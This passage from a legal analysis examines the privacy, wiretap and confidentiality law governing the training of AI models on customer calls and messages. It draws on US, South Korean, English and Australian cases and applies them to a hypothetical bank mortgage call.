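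A bank that declines a vendor's training option may therefore not prevent a lawsuit against the vendor. A contract that prohibits all training should help more, but a court that looks at what the vendor's technology can do might not treat a promise as enough. A vendor with zero data retention, meaning it promises not to store prompts and outputs after serving a request, could argue that it has nothing left to train on.

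The ruling only allowed the case to continue. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true, and Google can still win on the facts or on consent. The callers have since filed a third amended complaint, which concerns calls to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. Google moved to dismiss it in June 2026, arguing that these businesses had told callers, in notices Google requires, that outside providers record and assist with calls (MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026)). The callers replied in August that Google cannot derive its own consent from its clients' policies (MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026)). Google filed its final brief on the motion in September.

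### Rulings since *Ambriz*

In August 2025 the judge in *Taylor* also chose the capability test. ConverseNow's software answers restaurants' phones, and Eliza Taylor had ordered from a Domino's that used it, giving her name, address and card details to what she thought was the restaurant. The company advertised on its website a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations a month. This was evidence that it used calls for itself, so the complaint might well have survived under the extension test too. The judge explained that capability is enough for the clauses on tapping and eavesdropping, but the clause on use requires actual use.

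A federal court in San Diego took the same approach in November 2025 in *Valencia v Invoca*, a case about software that turns customers' calls into searchable transcripts and reports for the company they called. The court found allegations of both capability and actual use sufficient, according to Farley and Saladrigas (2026), *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*.

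Courts have also ruled for vendors, rejecting complaints that were vague about what the vendor did with the data or that alleged only storage. In *Lisota v Heartland Dental*, decided in January 2026, an Illinois federal court dismissed a claim over software that transcribed calls to dental clinics, summarised them and analysed the callers' mood. The claim relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The court held that AI analysis was essential to the service the provider sold. It distinguished cases in which a company had used intercepted conversations for targeted advertising, a separate business aim. Training a general model for other clients may be closer to the advertising cases, but the provider would argue that better transcription is what it sells.

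The federal Act also generally requires only one party's consent, which the bank can give. That consent does not count if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. The plaintiff in *Chamberlain v Granola* relies on this exception in a claim over Granola, an AI notetaker that captures meetings from a user's computer. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report an allegation that, on some plans, Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Other people in the meeting cannot opt out. A borrower would be in the same position if a bank's adviser used a tool like this on a mortgage call.

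A claim can also fail for lack of harm. In July 2026 a federal court dismissed *Thele v Google*, which concerned AI features in Gmail and other services. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that the AI read, and they could switch the features off. They have since amended their complaint. The mortgage caller could point to the dialysis as personal information, and she has no way to switch the AI off.

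Another defence depends on the telephone equipment. Section 632.7 of the California Act prohibits recording calls between certain types of telephone without consent. In *Guerra v Papa John's* (June 2026), a federal magistrate judge ruled for the pizza chain and its call-centre contractor because the agents used internet-connected computers, which were not landline, cordless or mobile phones. In *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), Loeb & Loeb, a firm that defends such cases, calls the ruling a fundamental shift. But the ruling interprets only section 632.7, and the firm still recommends clear recording announcements.

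California's legislature has narrowed the Act but left most of these suits unaffected. Senate Bill 690, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, ends private claims that websites and apps work as "pen registers", devices that log whom someone contacts. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) notes that the bill does not change sections 631 and 632. According to PPC Land, earlier drafts would have exempted commercial business purposes from both sections, which might have ended many of the suits against call-centre vendors.

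### Suits over bank calls

Two rulings from 2024 concern calls to banks. In *Gladstone v Amazon Web Services*, a customer discussed her banking with Capital One, which used Amazon's call-centre software. Amazon's terms allowed it to use the content of calls to develop its machine-learning technology. A federal court in Washington state applied the California Act and let the claim proceed. In *Turner v Nuance*, the vendor's software used recordings of bank customers' voices to verify identity and prevent fraud. The court refused to decide at an early stage whether customers who had agreed to recording by their bank had also agreed to recording by Nuance.

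Both customers sued the vendor but not the bank. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *State Laws Present Litigation Risks for Financial Industry’s Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) warns banks not to rely on this, because section 631 also applies to a party that helps an outsider listen. The law firm cites *Tate v VITAS Healthcare* (2025), in which a court found that clause relevant to a company that gave a vendor access to its calls for analysis. Banks have also faced claims over their own recordings, as in *Mulder v Wells Fargo* (2018), where a federal court held that Pennsylvania's all-party consent rule applied to a bank that had recorded automated calls to a customer.

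### What "this call may be recorded" covers

A caller who hears this announcement and stays on the line has a weak claim that the bank recorded her secretly, because she has agreed to a recording by the company she called and can expect its staff to listen. The announcement does not disclose that another company is on the line, that its software is analysing her as she speaks, or that it may keep her words for its own products.

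Farley and Saladrigas, who advise businesses, accept that the standard wording may not be enough when a vendor analyses the call live. The plaintiff in *Thompson v SoundHound AI*, a California state case, makes this argument. She called a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that SoundHound's voice agent took her order and card details, and that the company kept the information to improve its AI models. She quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company acts on its own behalf.

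Google's defence in *Ambriz* depends on fuller notices that mention outside providers. Even if the court accepts them, a caller who agrees that a provider may "assist" with her call has not clearly agreed that it may use the call to train models for other clients. A bank that allowed such training would need to tell callers about it before the conversation starts, and name the vendor or at least describe its role.

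### Broken promises and deleted models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, warned in a February 2024 post that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. In a January 2024 post, it warned companies that sell access to AI models that if they train on clients' data after promising not to, it may require them to delete the resulting models. The warning also covered promises in marketing materials and omissions that mislead clients.

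Neither post is binding, but the FTC had already obtained such orders. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which made a photo storage app. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most of them. The company used their photos to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete certain data and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2023 the home-camera company Ring agreed to delete models and algorithms derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

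Amazon's settlement the same year concerned voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, which are closer to conversation logs. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings for years and failed to delete them when parents asked. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and not to create or improve its products with data that customers had asked it to delete. All three companies settled, so no appeal court tested how far the FTC's power to order deletion goes. South Korea's privacy regulator has also ordered a company to destroy a model.

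A vendor that promises a bank not to train on its calls, then trains on them anyway, is close to the case the FTC described in 2024. If the calls had gone into a general product, the vendor might lose the model, which would hurt it more than a fine. The FTC has no authority over banks, but the Consumer Financial Protection Act bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. The FTC's approach may change. An executive order of December 2025 directed it to issue guidance on how its rules apply to AI models, according to Venable's *AI in Financial Services* (2026).

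Customers can also sue over changed terms. In *Khan v Figma*, users of a design program allege that the company changed its terms and then opted them in to AI training by default.

### The mortgage call in the United States

The wiretap claims depend heavily on when the vendor gets access. A bank that records a mortgage call with its own equipment and sends the file to a vendor a month later resembles the man in *Rogers*, who played his tape to others afterwards, and nobody has intercepted the call in transit. If the vendor's software transcribes the same call live, the bank needs the caller's consent to the vendor's presence, even if the vendor uses the call for the same training. Financial privacy law does not make this distinction, so a later transfer still has to satisfy Regulation P and state law.

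The table covers a caller in California who heard only that the call might be recorded and has not opted in to or out of anything.

| Use | Regulation P and state financial privacy law | California wiretap law |
|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Not restricted by Regulation P | Probably no breach, since the bank is a party and announced the recording |
| Vendor-hosted tuning | Allowed if the contract limits the vendor to the bank's purposes | Real risk if the vendor listens live and could use the calls itself; little if it receives recordings later |
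| Vendor's own training | No exception clearly fits; federal law allows it after notice and silence, but California requires explicit consent | Strong claim against a vendor that listens live, and possibly against the bank for helping |
| Leak through output | Disclosure without notice if an outsider receives identifiable information | Does not apply to the leak itself |

The husband has few options under any of these laws. He was not on the call, so the recording captured no conversation of his, and he is not the bank's customer. If the bank kept the mention of his dialysis in a masked transcript, Regulation P might not cover it.

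Regulation P applies more easily to a leak to another customer, because it does not require the bank to have intended the disclosure. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act also obliges banks to keep customer information secure. If the model's answer named nobody, the bank could rely on the exclusion for blind data.

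## South Korea: penalties for training on private chats and payment data

South Korea's privacy regulator has focused on what people agreed to when they handed over their data, whereas the California lawsuits depend largely on whether a vendor was listening while a customer spoke. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), enforces a general data protection law called the Personal Information Protection Act. In 2021 it penalised Scatter Lab, a software company that had built a chatbot from private messages. In 2025 it penalised the payment company Kakao Pay for sending customers' data to Alipay, which built a scoring model for Apple, and it ordered Alipay to destroy the model. Neither Scatter Lab nor Kakao Pay is a bank, but a bank that trains on its customers' calls would face similar questions about consent.

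### How private messages became a chatbot

Scatter Lab ran two relationship-advice apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users submitted conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. From February 2020 to January 2021 the company used these conversations to develop and run Iruda, a chatbot on Facebook Messenger with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. Complaints about its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks led to press reports, and the commission opened an investigation on 12 January 2021.

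Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. The company had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and Iruda answered users by sending them one of these messages.

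Iruda's database revealed more than its training did, because the chatbot answered with sentences that real women had written to someone else. Researchers have measured how often fine-tuned models reproduce their training data, but Iruda could repeat a private message without memorising it. A bank would run the same risk with a help-line assistant that searched old calls and quoted them to new callers.

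Between October 2019 and January 2021, Scatter Lab also published 1,431 KakaoTalk messages alongside AI models on GitHub, a website where developers share code. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) reports that the messages contained 22 first names and 34 names of districts or neighbourhoods. They also showed the users' gender and whether they were talking to a friend or a partner. None of the names included a surname, but the commission still found a breach. Under the Act, a company that gives pseudonymised data to others must not include information that could identify someone. A record of a mortgage call that omits the caller's name but mentions the paper mill could fail the same test.

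### Why "new service development" was not consent

The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" as a purpose, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as consent. According to Park, a partner at a Korean law firm, the commission rejected this because it doubted that users had agreed to a new service that could show their conversations to other people. It also reasoned that users could not have foreseen from that phrase that their messages would help to develop and run Iruda, and that they had lost some control over their data and might suffer harm they could not predict. The commission concluded that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them.

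The point about showing conversations to others depends on the reply database. A company that only trained a model on masked messages could argue that it had not shown anyone's conversations to others. It would still have to explain how people seeking relationship advice could have foreseen that their messages would be used to train a chatbot. In its 2026 guidelines, Singapore's regulator took a similar view of the phrase "new product development".

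The commission's chairman, Jong-in Yoon, said that even the experts had disagreed about the case and that the debate had been more intense than ever before. He took the decision to mean that companies must clearly inform people and get their explicit consent before reusing data collected for a particular service.

Park has some sympathy for companies that write vague clauses, since they can hardly go back to everyone for fresh consent when they later think of a new use for old messages. Park points to amendments to the Act that offer another route by allowing companies to use pseudonymised data to develop new services. But finding and removing all the personal information in free text is very difficult, and a company may not know how much cleaning is enough. Park therefore argues that the law should not punish a company that misses something without intent or gross negligence. This protection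 would not have helped Scatter Lab, because it had not tried to clean its training data.

### The penalty and the damages suit

On 28 April 2021 the commission announced corrective orders and penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations. According to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the total was made up of a 55.5 million won fine and a 47.8 million won penalty. It came to about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each user whose messages went into the training data. Some of the violations did not involve training. Scatter Lab was also accused of collecting data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

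Users also sued. About 300 people were ready to join a collective lawsuit in January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. In June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs because Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. The company had argued that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that training counted as scientific research, which does not require consent. The court rejected both arguments, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

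The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won, or roughly $73 to $290. Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). If all 600,000 users had sued and received the lowest amount, the company would have owed 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the commission's penalty. The actual cost is far lower because most users did not sue, but a bank with millions of recorded calls could not assume that few of its customers would sue.

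In January 2021, before the commission reached its decision, Scatter Lab had decided to discard Iruda's database and conversation model. Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company would do so once the investigations ended. Scatter Lab planned to delete the conversations stored by the two apps only on request, and it maintained that there was no legal problem with its users' consent.

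### Kakao Pay, Alipay and Apple

Customers can pay for purchases in Apple's App Store with Kakao Pay. Apple wanted to know whether each customer would have enough money to cover their purchases, so it commissioned Alipay, a Chinese payment company, to calculate a Non-Sufficient Funds (NSF) score for each one. Alipay needed Kakao Pay's data to calculate the scores.

According to PIPC (2025), Kakao Pay sent its users' data to Alipay three times between April and July 2018 to help Alipay build the scoring model. These transfers covered about 16 million people and 24 types of data, including account balances and the number of payments, top-ups and transfers over the past seven days. From 27 June 2019 to 21 May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, covering about 40 million people in all. Alipay used the daily data to calculate scores and update the model. According to Asia Economy's *Kakao Pay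 Transferred Customer Information of Over 40 Million to China's Alibaba*, the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects Korean financial firms, counted about 54.2 billion records sent since April 2018.

Most of these people did not need a score, because fewer than 20 per cent of them used Apple's mobile devices, but Kakao Pay sent Android users' data as well. Kakao Pay was the only Korean payment method linked to Apple accounts that had scores calculated through Alipay's system, which suggests that Apple could accept payments without them.

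Kakao Pay has emphasised that it hashed the data before sending it, but hashed data of this kind is pseudonymised, not anonymised. Hashing uses a fixed formula to turn a phone number into a string of characters, so the same number always gives the same string. This hides the number from a casual reader, but anyone who knows the formula and has a list of phone numbers can hash the list and look for matches. The system also had to link each score to the right customer, because Apple requested scores for particular users.

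### Why the outsourcing defence failed

Under Korean law, a business that entrusts data processing to a contractor abroad must tell people about it, for example in its privacy policy. It needs their separate consent if it provides the data to a third party abroad that will use it for its own purposes. The commission added that a transfer stops being entrustment when the recipient takes on responsibility for the processing.

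Kakao Pay argued that Alipay was its contractor. But the Financial Supervisory Service reviewed all nine contracts between the two companies and found nothing that entrusted Alipay with calculating the scores, according to the news site Bizhankook.

In June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its penalty. According to Asia Economy's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*, the court, like the commission, regarded Alipay as Apple's contractor, which meant that Kakao Pay had provided its customers' data to a third party, Apple. Apple used the scores to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases singly or together.

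Customers had not consented either. They had agreed to the use of their data to identify them, verify their identity and settle bills. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reported that the court held this was not specific and clear consent to the transfer or the scoring. The court also noted that Kakao Pay had sent information about people who did not use Apple's services.

Apple received only scores, not the underlying data, which complicates this reasoning. According to Kang (2026), in *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized*, the commission responded by treating the raw data sent to Alipay as legally equivalent to the scores sent to Apple. Companies in the industry fear that the same treatment could apply whenever a specialist processes raw data and gives its client only the results, as in fraud detection, credit scoring and AI model development. They see a greater risk if the specialist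 uses its own algorithms.

For vendor-hosted tuning, this fear seems exaggerated. A bank that hires a vendor to tune its help-line model orders the work and uses the result itself, whereas Kakao Pay supplied data for a job that another company had ordered. The ruling poses a much greater risk to a vendor that trains its own models on the calls, because it would be using them for its own business. One executive told Asia Economy that contracts must prevent overseas partners from using customer data to develop their own platforms.

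Kakao Pay appealed on 24 June 2026, and the appeal was still pending in July. The company maintains that the data remained its own and that the transfers were essential to the work it had outsourced (손, 2026, *카카오페이 "알리페이 제공은 업무 위탁"…과징금 59억 판결에 항소*). By July, another regulator, the Financial Services Commission, had also notified Kakao Pay of a fine of about 13 billion won, more than twice the privacy penalty, and police were investigating possible violations of the Credit Information Act. Critics object to several authorities punishing the same conduct, but a bank that mishandled its customers' calls could easily face action from several authorities too.

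### The order to destroy the model

The privacy commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won, about $4.16 million, in January 2025. It fined Apple about 2.4 billion won for not telling users that Alipay would process their data abroad. Apple's privacy policy named another contractor but omitted Alipay. The commission did not fine Alipay but ordered it to destroy the scoring model, because the model was built on unlawfully transferred data.

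*South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the order as putting South Korea at the leading edge of privacy practice. The US Federal Trade Commission had obtained similar orders since 2021, but through settlements with the companies. Lee and Swift (2025), in *South Korea redefines privacy accountability with Alipay as test case*, see enforcement shifting from the mishandled data to the products companies build from it.

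The order should worry vendors because it concerned how the data had reached Alipay. English equity protects a vendor that reasonably believes its client may share the information and uses it only for the agreed purpose. A vendor in Alipay's position, however, could avoid a fine and still lose its product because its client had not obtained consent. Kakao Pay is challenging only the sanctions against it, so its lawsuit is unlikely to resolve how far the power to order destruction extends.

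The commission's power to order a model destroyed would be harder to apply to a large language model. Alipay's model was built to score Kakao Pay's users and was trained on their data. If a vendor had added one bank's calls to a much larger training set, the commission would have to decide whether to order the destruction of a model trained mostly on lawful material. The answer may be simpler for a fine-tuned model, because a vendor that had trained only a small set of additional parameters on the calls could delete those and keep the original model.

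### From a chat app to a bank

Scatter Lab had no banker's duty to keep its users' secrets, and the commission decided both cases under general data protection law. The commission's view of consent should apply even more strongly to a bank, whose customers expect secrecy and often have little choice about what they disclose. But bank secrecy rules differ in the consent they require. The Korean reasoning fits well with English law, which does not infer consent from a practice that customers do not know about. It would have little influence under the American Regulation P, which accepts silence after a proper notice as enough.

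The reasoning about Alipay applies more easily to secrecy rules in other countries. The Swiss agent argument and Singapore's outsourcing exception both hold only if the vendor works for the bank. But a bank that satisfied the Korean privacy commission could still breach its duty of confidentiality in England, where even a vendor that follows the bank's instructions may count as a third party.

The destruction order carries over least, because it depends on a regulator's powers over personal data.

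The table applies the two cases to the mortgage call, on the assumption that the bank's terms mention only the development of new services and that the caller has given no other consent.

| Use | Closest part of the Korean cases | Likely result under the Personal Information Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| In-house training | Scatter Lab's training on users' messages | Breach if the bank relies on the general clause; careful pseudonymisation may offer another route |
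| Vendor-hosted tuning | Kakao Pay's claim that Alipay was its contractor | Possible as entrustment if the vendor works only for the bank and the bank tells customers about it |
| Vendor's own training | Kakao Pay's provision of data for another company's purpose | Breach without specific consent; the vendor could lose the model |
| Leak through output | Iruda's replies and the messages on GitHub | Breach if the output could identify the caller |

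The husband is in a similar position to the people who had exchanged messages with Scatter Lab's users, because logging in to an app cannot show consent from someone who never opened it.

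## Medical confidentiality: patient data, anonymisation and implied consent

Scatter Lab defended its chatbot by arguing that it had pseudonymised users' messages and that logging in counted as consent. Companies that want to train on conversations often make broader versions of both arguments, claiming that the duty of confidentiality does not cover anonymised data and that a customer who agrees to a service also agrees to its improvement. Health organisations have faced these questions for longer than banks. Anonymisation has worked as a defence for prescriptions and scans, but a London hospital group failed to persuade the regulator that patients had implicitly consented to the testing of an app.

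### Prescriptions without names

In the late 1990s the American company Source Informatics wanted to sell drug companies information about what British GPs prescribed, to help them target their marketing. Pharmacists would download the data from their records, leave out anything that identified patients and receive a payment. The Department of Health said in a policy document that such schemes were a breach of confidence, and the company asked the High Court to declare the policy wrong. It lost in May 1999. Mr Justice Latham held that patients implicitly consented to the use of their information for treatment and related purposes, but not to its sale to drug companies.

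The Court of Appeal reversed his decision in December 1999, in *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics*. CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000) summarises the reasoning. The law aims to protect the personal privacy of the person who confides. A patient does not own the prescription form or the information on it, and cannot control what the pharmacist does with that information unless her privacy is at risk. The pharmacist does owe her a duty of good faith, which the court assessed by asking whether the scheme would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience. The court thought it would not, because no buyer could learn anything about any patient. Since there was no breach, the company did not need the patients' consent.

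The court called the department's arguments "not merely unconvincing but wholly unreal", according to Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence*. *Court sanctions use of anonymised patient data* (Richards, 2000) lists the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, and the Medical Research Council among the company's supporters. Medical research also uses anonymised records, so a ruling for the department could have affected much more than marketing. In April 2000 a health minister told Parliament that the government had no plans to legislate, according to Hansard (2000), the official record of debates.

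Beyleveld and Histed (2000), in *Betrayal of Confidence in the Court of Appeal*, criticised the ruling, which lets a pharmacist profit from what patients confide as long as nobody can tell who they are. A patient may object to how her information is used, for example to help a company market a drug that she thinks doctors prescribe too freely, and removing her name does not answer that objection. In *CF Partners*, the High Court later treated use for a different purpose as misuse, which is closer to the critics' view, but the information in that case concerned an identifiable client.

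The conscience test in *Source Informatics* has held up less well than the decision itself. Dame Fiona Caldicott, who as National Data Guardian advised on the use of patient data in England, objected to the test in a letter to the Information Commissioner (National Data Guardian (2018)). She pointed out that the case concerned anonymised data and came before the Human Rights Act took effect. Since then, courts have asked what the patient could reasonably expect. In *Campbell v MGN* (2004), Lord Hope considered how a reasonable person who needed the same treatment would see a disclosure. The change matters for banks because an employee may feel no guilt about a new product that would surprise most customers.

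### Scans without names

I-MED, Australia's largest radiology network, shared patient data for AI training without telling patients or asking for their consent. In 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) accepted its argument that it did not have to, because the data no longer identified anyone. I-MED had given the data to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, to train a model that helps radiologists read scans. According to the OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, the company shared fewer than 30 million imaging sessions and a similar number of written reports between April 2020 and January 2022.

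I-MED separated the data from its main records and scanned it with text-recognition software. It hashed names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers, shifted dates at random within a set number of years, and grouped unusual values so that they would not identify anyone. It also blacked out text on the images and near their edges. The contract barred Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable and from passing the data on. In a very small number of cases the process missed personal information. Annalise.ai reported these cases to I-MED, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material.

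The regulator's guidance allows a very low risk of identifying someone, judged in the context in which the recipient holds the data. Staff reviewed samples and found no identifiable information, and the commissioner closed the inquiry without further action. Hashing was not enough in Kakao Pay's case in South Korea, but its system had to link each score to a customer, while Annalise.ai had no reason to know whose scan it was using.

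The decision carries less weight than a court ruling. The commissioner closed a preliminary inquiry, stated that the report did not endorse I-MED's practices, and considered only Australia's Privacy Act, not a doctor's duty of confidence. It is still the closest precedent for a vendor training its own AI on health data without consent.

### Why a conversation is harder to anonymise

The OAIC describes de-identification as two steps. An organisation first removes direct identifiers, such as names and dates of birth, and then removes or alters anything else that could single someone out, such as a rare characteristic or an unusual combination of ordinary ones. For a prescription, the first step removes most of the identifying information, because the record has only a few fixed fields and a pharmacist can leave out the patient's details by exporting only the doctor, the drug and the quantity.

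In the mortgage call, software can delete the caller's name, address and account number, but the closed mill, the missed payment and the dialysis remain. Suppose 60 of the mill's 400 employees were women with a mortgage at this bank. Probably only one of those 60 has a husband who has just started dialysis. None of these facts is an identifier, and most are common across the country, but together they probably describe one family.

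I-MED's methods do not transfer easily to customer calls. Its software could group unusual values because it could compare each one with millions of others in the same field. A call transcript has no such fields, so software cannot simply count how rare a detail is. Shifting the date of a call does not help much either, because anyone who remembers when the mill closed can work out the real date. A recording also contains the caller's voice, and if transcription software turns the surname Marsh into "march", a tool that looks for names may miss it.

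I-MED did share written reports, so it is possible to de-identify free text. But customer calls are probably harder to de-identify than radiology reports. A radiologist describes an image in professional vocabulary and has little reason to mention the patient's employer, while a caller may bring up details of her life at any point in the conversation.

A careful editor could probably make the transcript anonymous by replacing the mill with "her employer", the dialysis with "an illness in the family" and the hospital with "close to home". Doing this reliably for every call is harder. If redaction tools missed a revealing combination in one call in a thousand, a set of 100,000 calls would still contain 100 calls with a recognisable customer.

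The models also differ in their output. A diagnostic model returns a finding about a new scan, while a help-line model returns sentences that the caller's neighbour may read.

### The Royal Free and implied consent for care

When data still identifies people, an organisation needs another justification for using it, and health services often rely on implied consent. Patients expect the doctors and nurses who treat them to share information, so staff may do this without asking each time. GMC guidance from 2009 applied this to sharing within the healthcare team. Doctors should generally ask patients before disclosing identifiable information for purposes other than care or local clinical audit (checking the quality of a service).

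In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to give patient records to Google for use by its AI company DeepMind. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to identify patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. According to the Court of Appeal judgment in *Prismall v Google* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024), the trust transferred identifiable records of about 1.6 million people. Some of them had only had a blood test processed in the trust's laboratories, and some records included clinicians' free-text notes. DeepMind designed the app with invented data but used real records to test its safety.

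The companies' contract allowed them to use the records for more than the app. DeepMind also obtained ethics approval for a machine-learning project to predict kidney injury, but did not pursue it. The case is therefore about testing software with patient records, not training a model on them.

The trust argued that testing was part of direct care, so patients had implicitly consented. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that the trust had broken data protection law. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), patients had not been adequately informed about the test. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* reports that the regulator also rejected the direct-care argument. Caldicott had told the trust that February that doctors could not rely on an app still under test, so any help it gave patients was secondary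 to the purpose of the transfer. She also questioned whether it was proportionate to use so many people's records for a system that would benefit relatively few of them.

The case is also relevant to in-house training. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* argues that DeepMind's role was in many ways "a red herring", because most of the criticisms would have applied if the hospital had built and tested the app itself. An institution that trains a model in-house avoids disclosing data to a vendor, but it still has to explain why people would expect the new use.

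The law of confidence remains less settled than data protection law. A 2018 audit by the law firm Linklaters concluded that the trust had not breached its duty to patients. The audit relied on the conscience test from *Source Informatics* and described DeepMind as a "confidential agent", much as Swiss banks describe their vendors. Caldicott rejected this approach and restated in 2019, in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*, that implied consent had not been an appropriate basis. The ICO closed the case that year after the trust completed the required changes.

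### Why the patients' class claim failed

Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He first brought a data protection claim but abandoned it after the Supreme Court blocked a similar mass claim in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). His second claim, for misuse of private information, failed in the High Court in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2024.

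The claim failed because of the procedure he used. In an English representative action, one person sues for everyone who has "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides accepted that every member of the class therefore had to have a realistic prospect of winning. The courts tested this by imagining the member with the weakest case. This person had visited a hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and had already written about the visit on social media. Their record barely mentioned the reason for the visit. They could not reasonably expect the information to be private. Because the class might include such a person, the whole claim failed.

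Sharp and the other judges avoided endorsing what Google had done. Patients normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes, and both sides accepted that individual patients might still win if they sued in time. The judges disliked Google's reliance on two patients who had given press interviews about their treatment, including Prismall, who had supported organ donation. They also declined to define direct care, although the High Court had found that it covered some, but by no means all, of the companies' uses.

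The mortgage caller could easily describe private information that her bank had misused. A single claim on behalf of everyone who called the hardship line would face the problem that defeated the claim in Prismall, because some callers only asked about opening hours and others had posted about their debts online. English law makes large claims over training data difficult to bring, whereas callers in California can seek a fixed sum for each violation.

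### Recorded consultations

In late 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital and clinic group, over Abridge, an AI tool that records consultations and drafts medical notes (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). He alleges that he learned of the recording only when he read the notes of his July appointment. The notes stated that he had agreed to be recorded, which he denies. According to the complaint, the software inserted such statements automatically. He also says that when he complained, the clinic apologised and told him the vendor might keep the file for about a month. The suit's estimate is that the tool may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

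The claim relies on both California's all-party consent rule and the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which requires written authorisation before a provider shares identifiable medical information with outside companies. The plaintiffs also allege that Abridge stored recordings to improve its AI, according to Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent*. The case was still open in spring 2026, when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reported similar suits against Sutter Health and MemorialCare.

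More lawsuits followed in November 2026. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a claim under Pennsylvania's wiretap law. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) describes a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio that centres on training. The suit alleges that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products and that the hospital did not mention the training in some of the information it gave parents. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. If the parents are right, some families agreed to a recording for the doctor's notes and unknowingly supplied training data.

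The main US federal rule is the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A vendor that handles records for a hospital may use them only as its contract and the law allow. With narrow exceptions, the contract cannot permit a use that would be unlawful for the hospital itself. One exception covers the vendor's "proper management and administration". Those words fit accounting or legal compliance better than building software for other hospitals, although a vendor could argue that they include improving its product. Tuning a model for the hospital's own use is easier to justify, because a hospital may use records to improve its own care without each patient's authorisation. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so they turn to state law and wiretap law.

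HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data, and a vendor may de-identify records itself if its contract allows this. Either an expert must determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the organisation must remove 18 types of identifier relating to the patient, her relatives, household members and employers. These include names, most places smaller than a state, dates more precise than a year and voice prints. An organisation using the second method must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify her.

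If the mortgage caller had told her story to a clinic, the second method would remove the names of the mill and the town, but the statements that a paper mill had closed and that her husband was on dialysis could stay. Only the actual-knowledge condition would then protect her, and it is of little use if nobody at the clinic reads the transcript.

In an early ruling on a different point, a Washington State judge held that patients have no right to the AI recordings of their visits, and likened the audio to handwritten notes (American Medical Association, *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). A hospital that defends its recordings as a temporary aid to writing notes would find it awkward to explain why a vendor had kept them to train a product.

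### What a bank can borrow

A bank can rely on the reasoning in *Source Informatics* if its transcripts are truly anonymous. An English court would probably not treat text that nobody can link to a customer as a disclosure of her affairs. But the Court of Appeal decided that case in equity, and a bank also has a contract with its customer. If the contract limits what the bank may do with recorded calls, anonymising them does not remove that limit.

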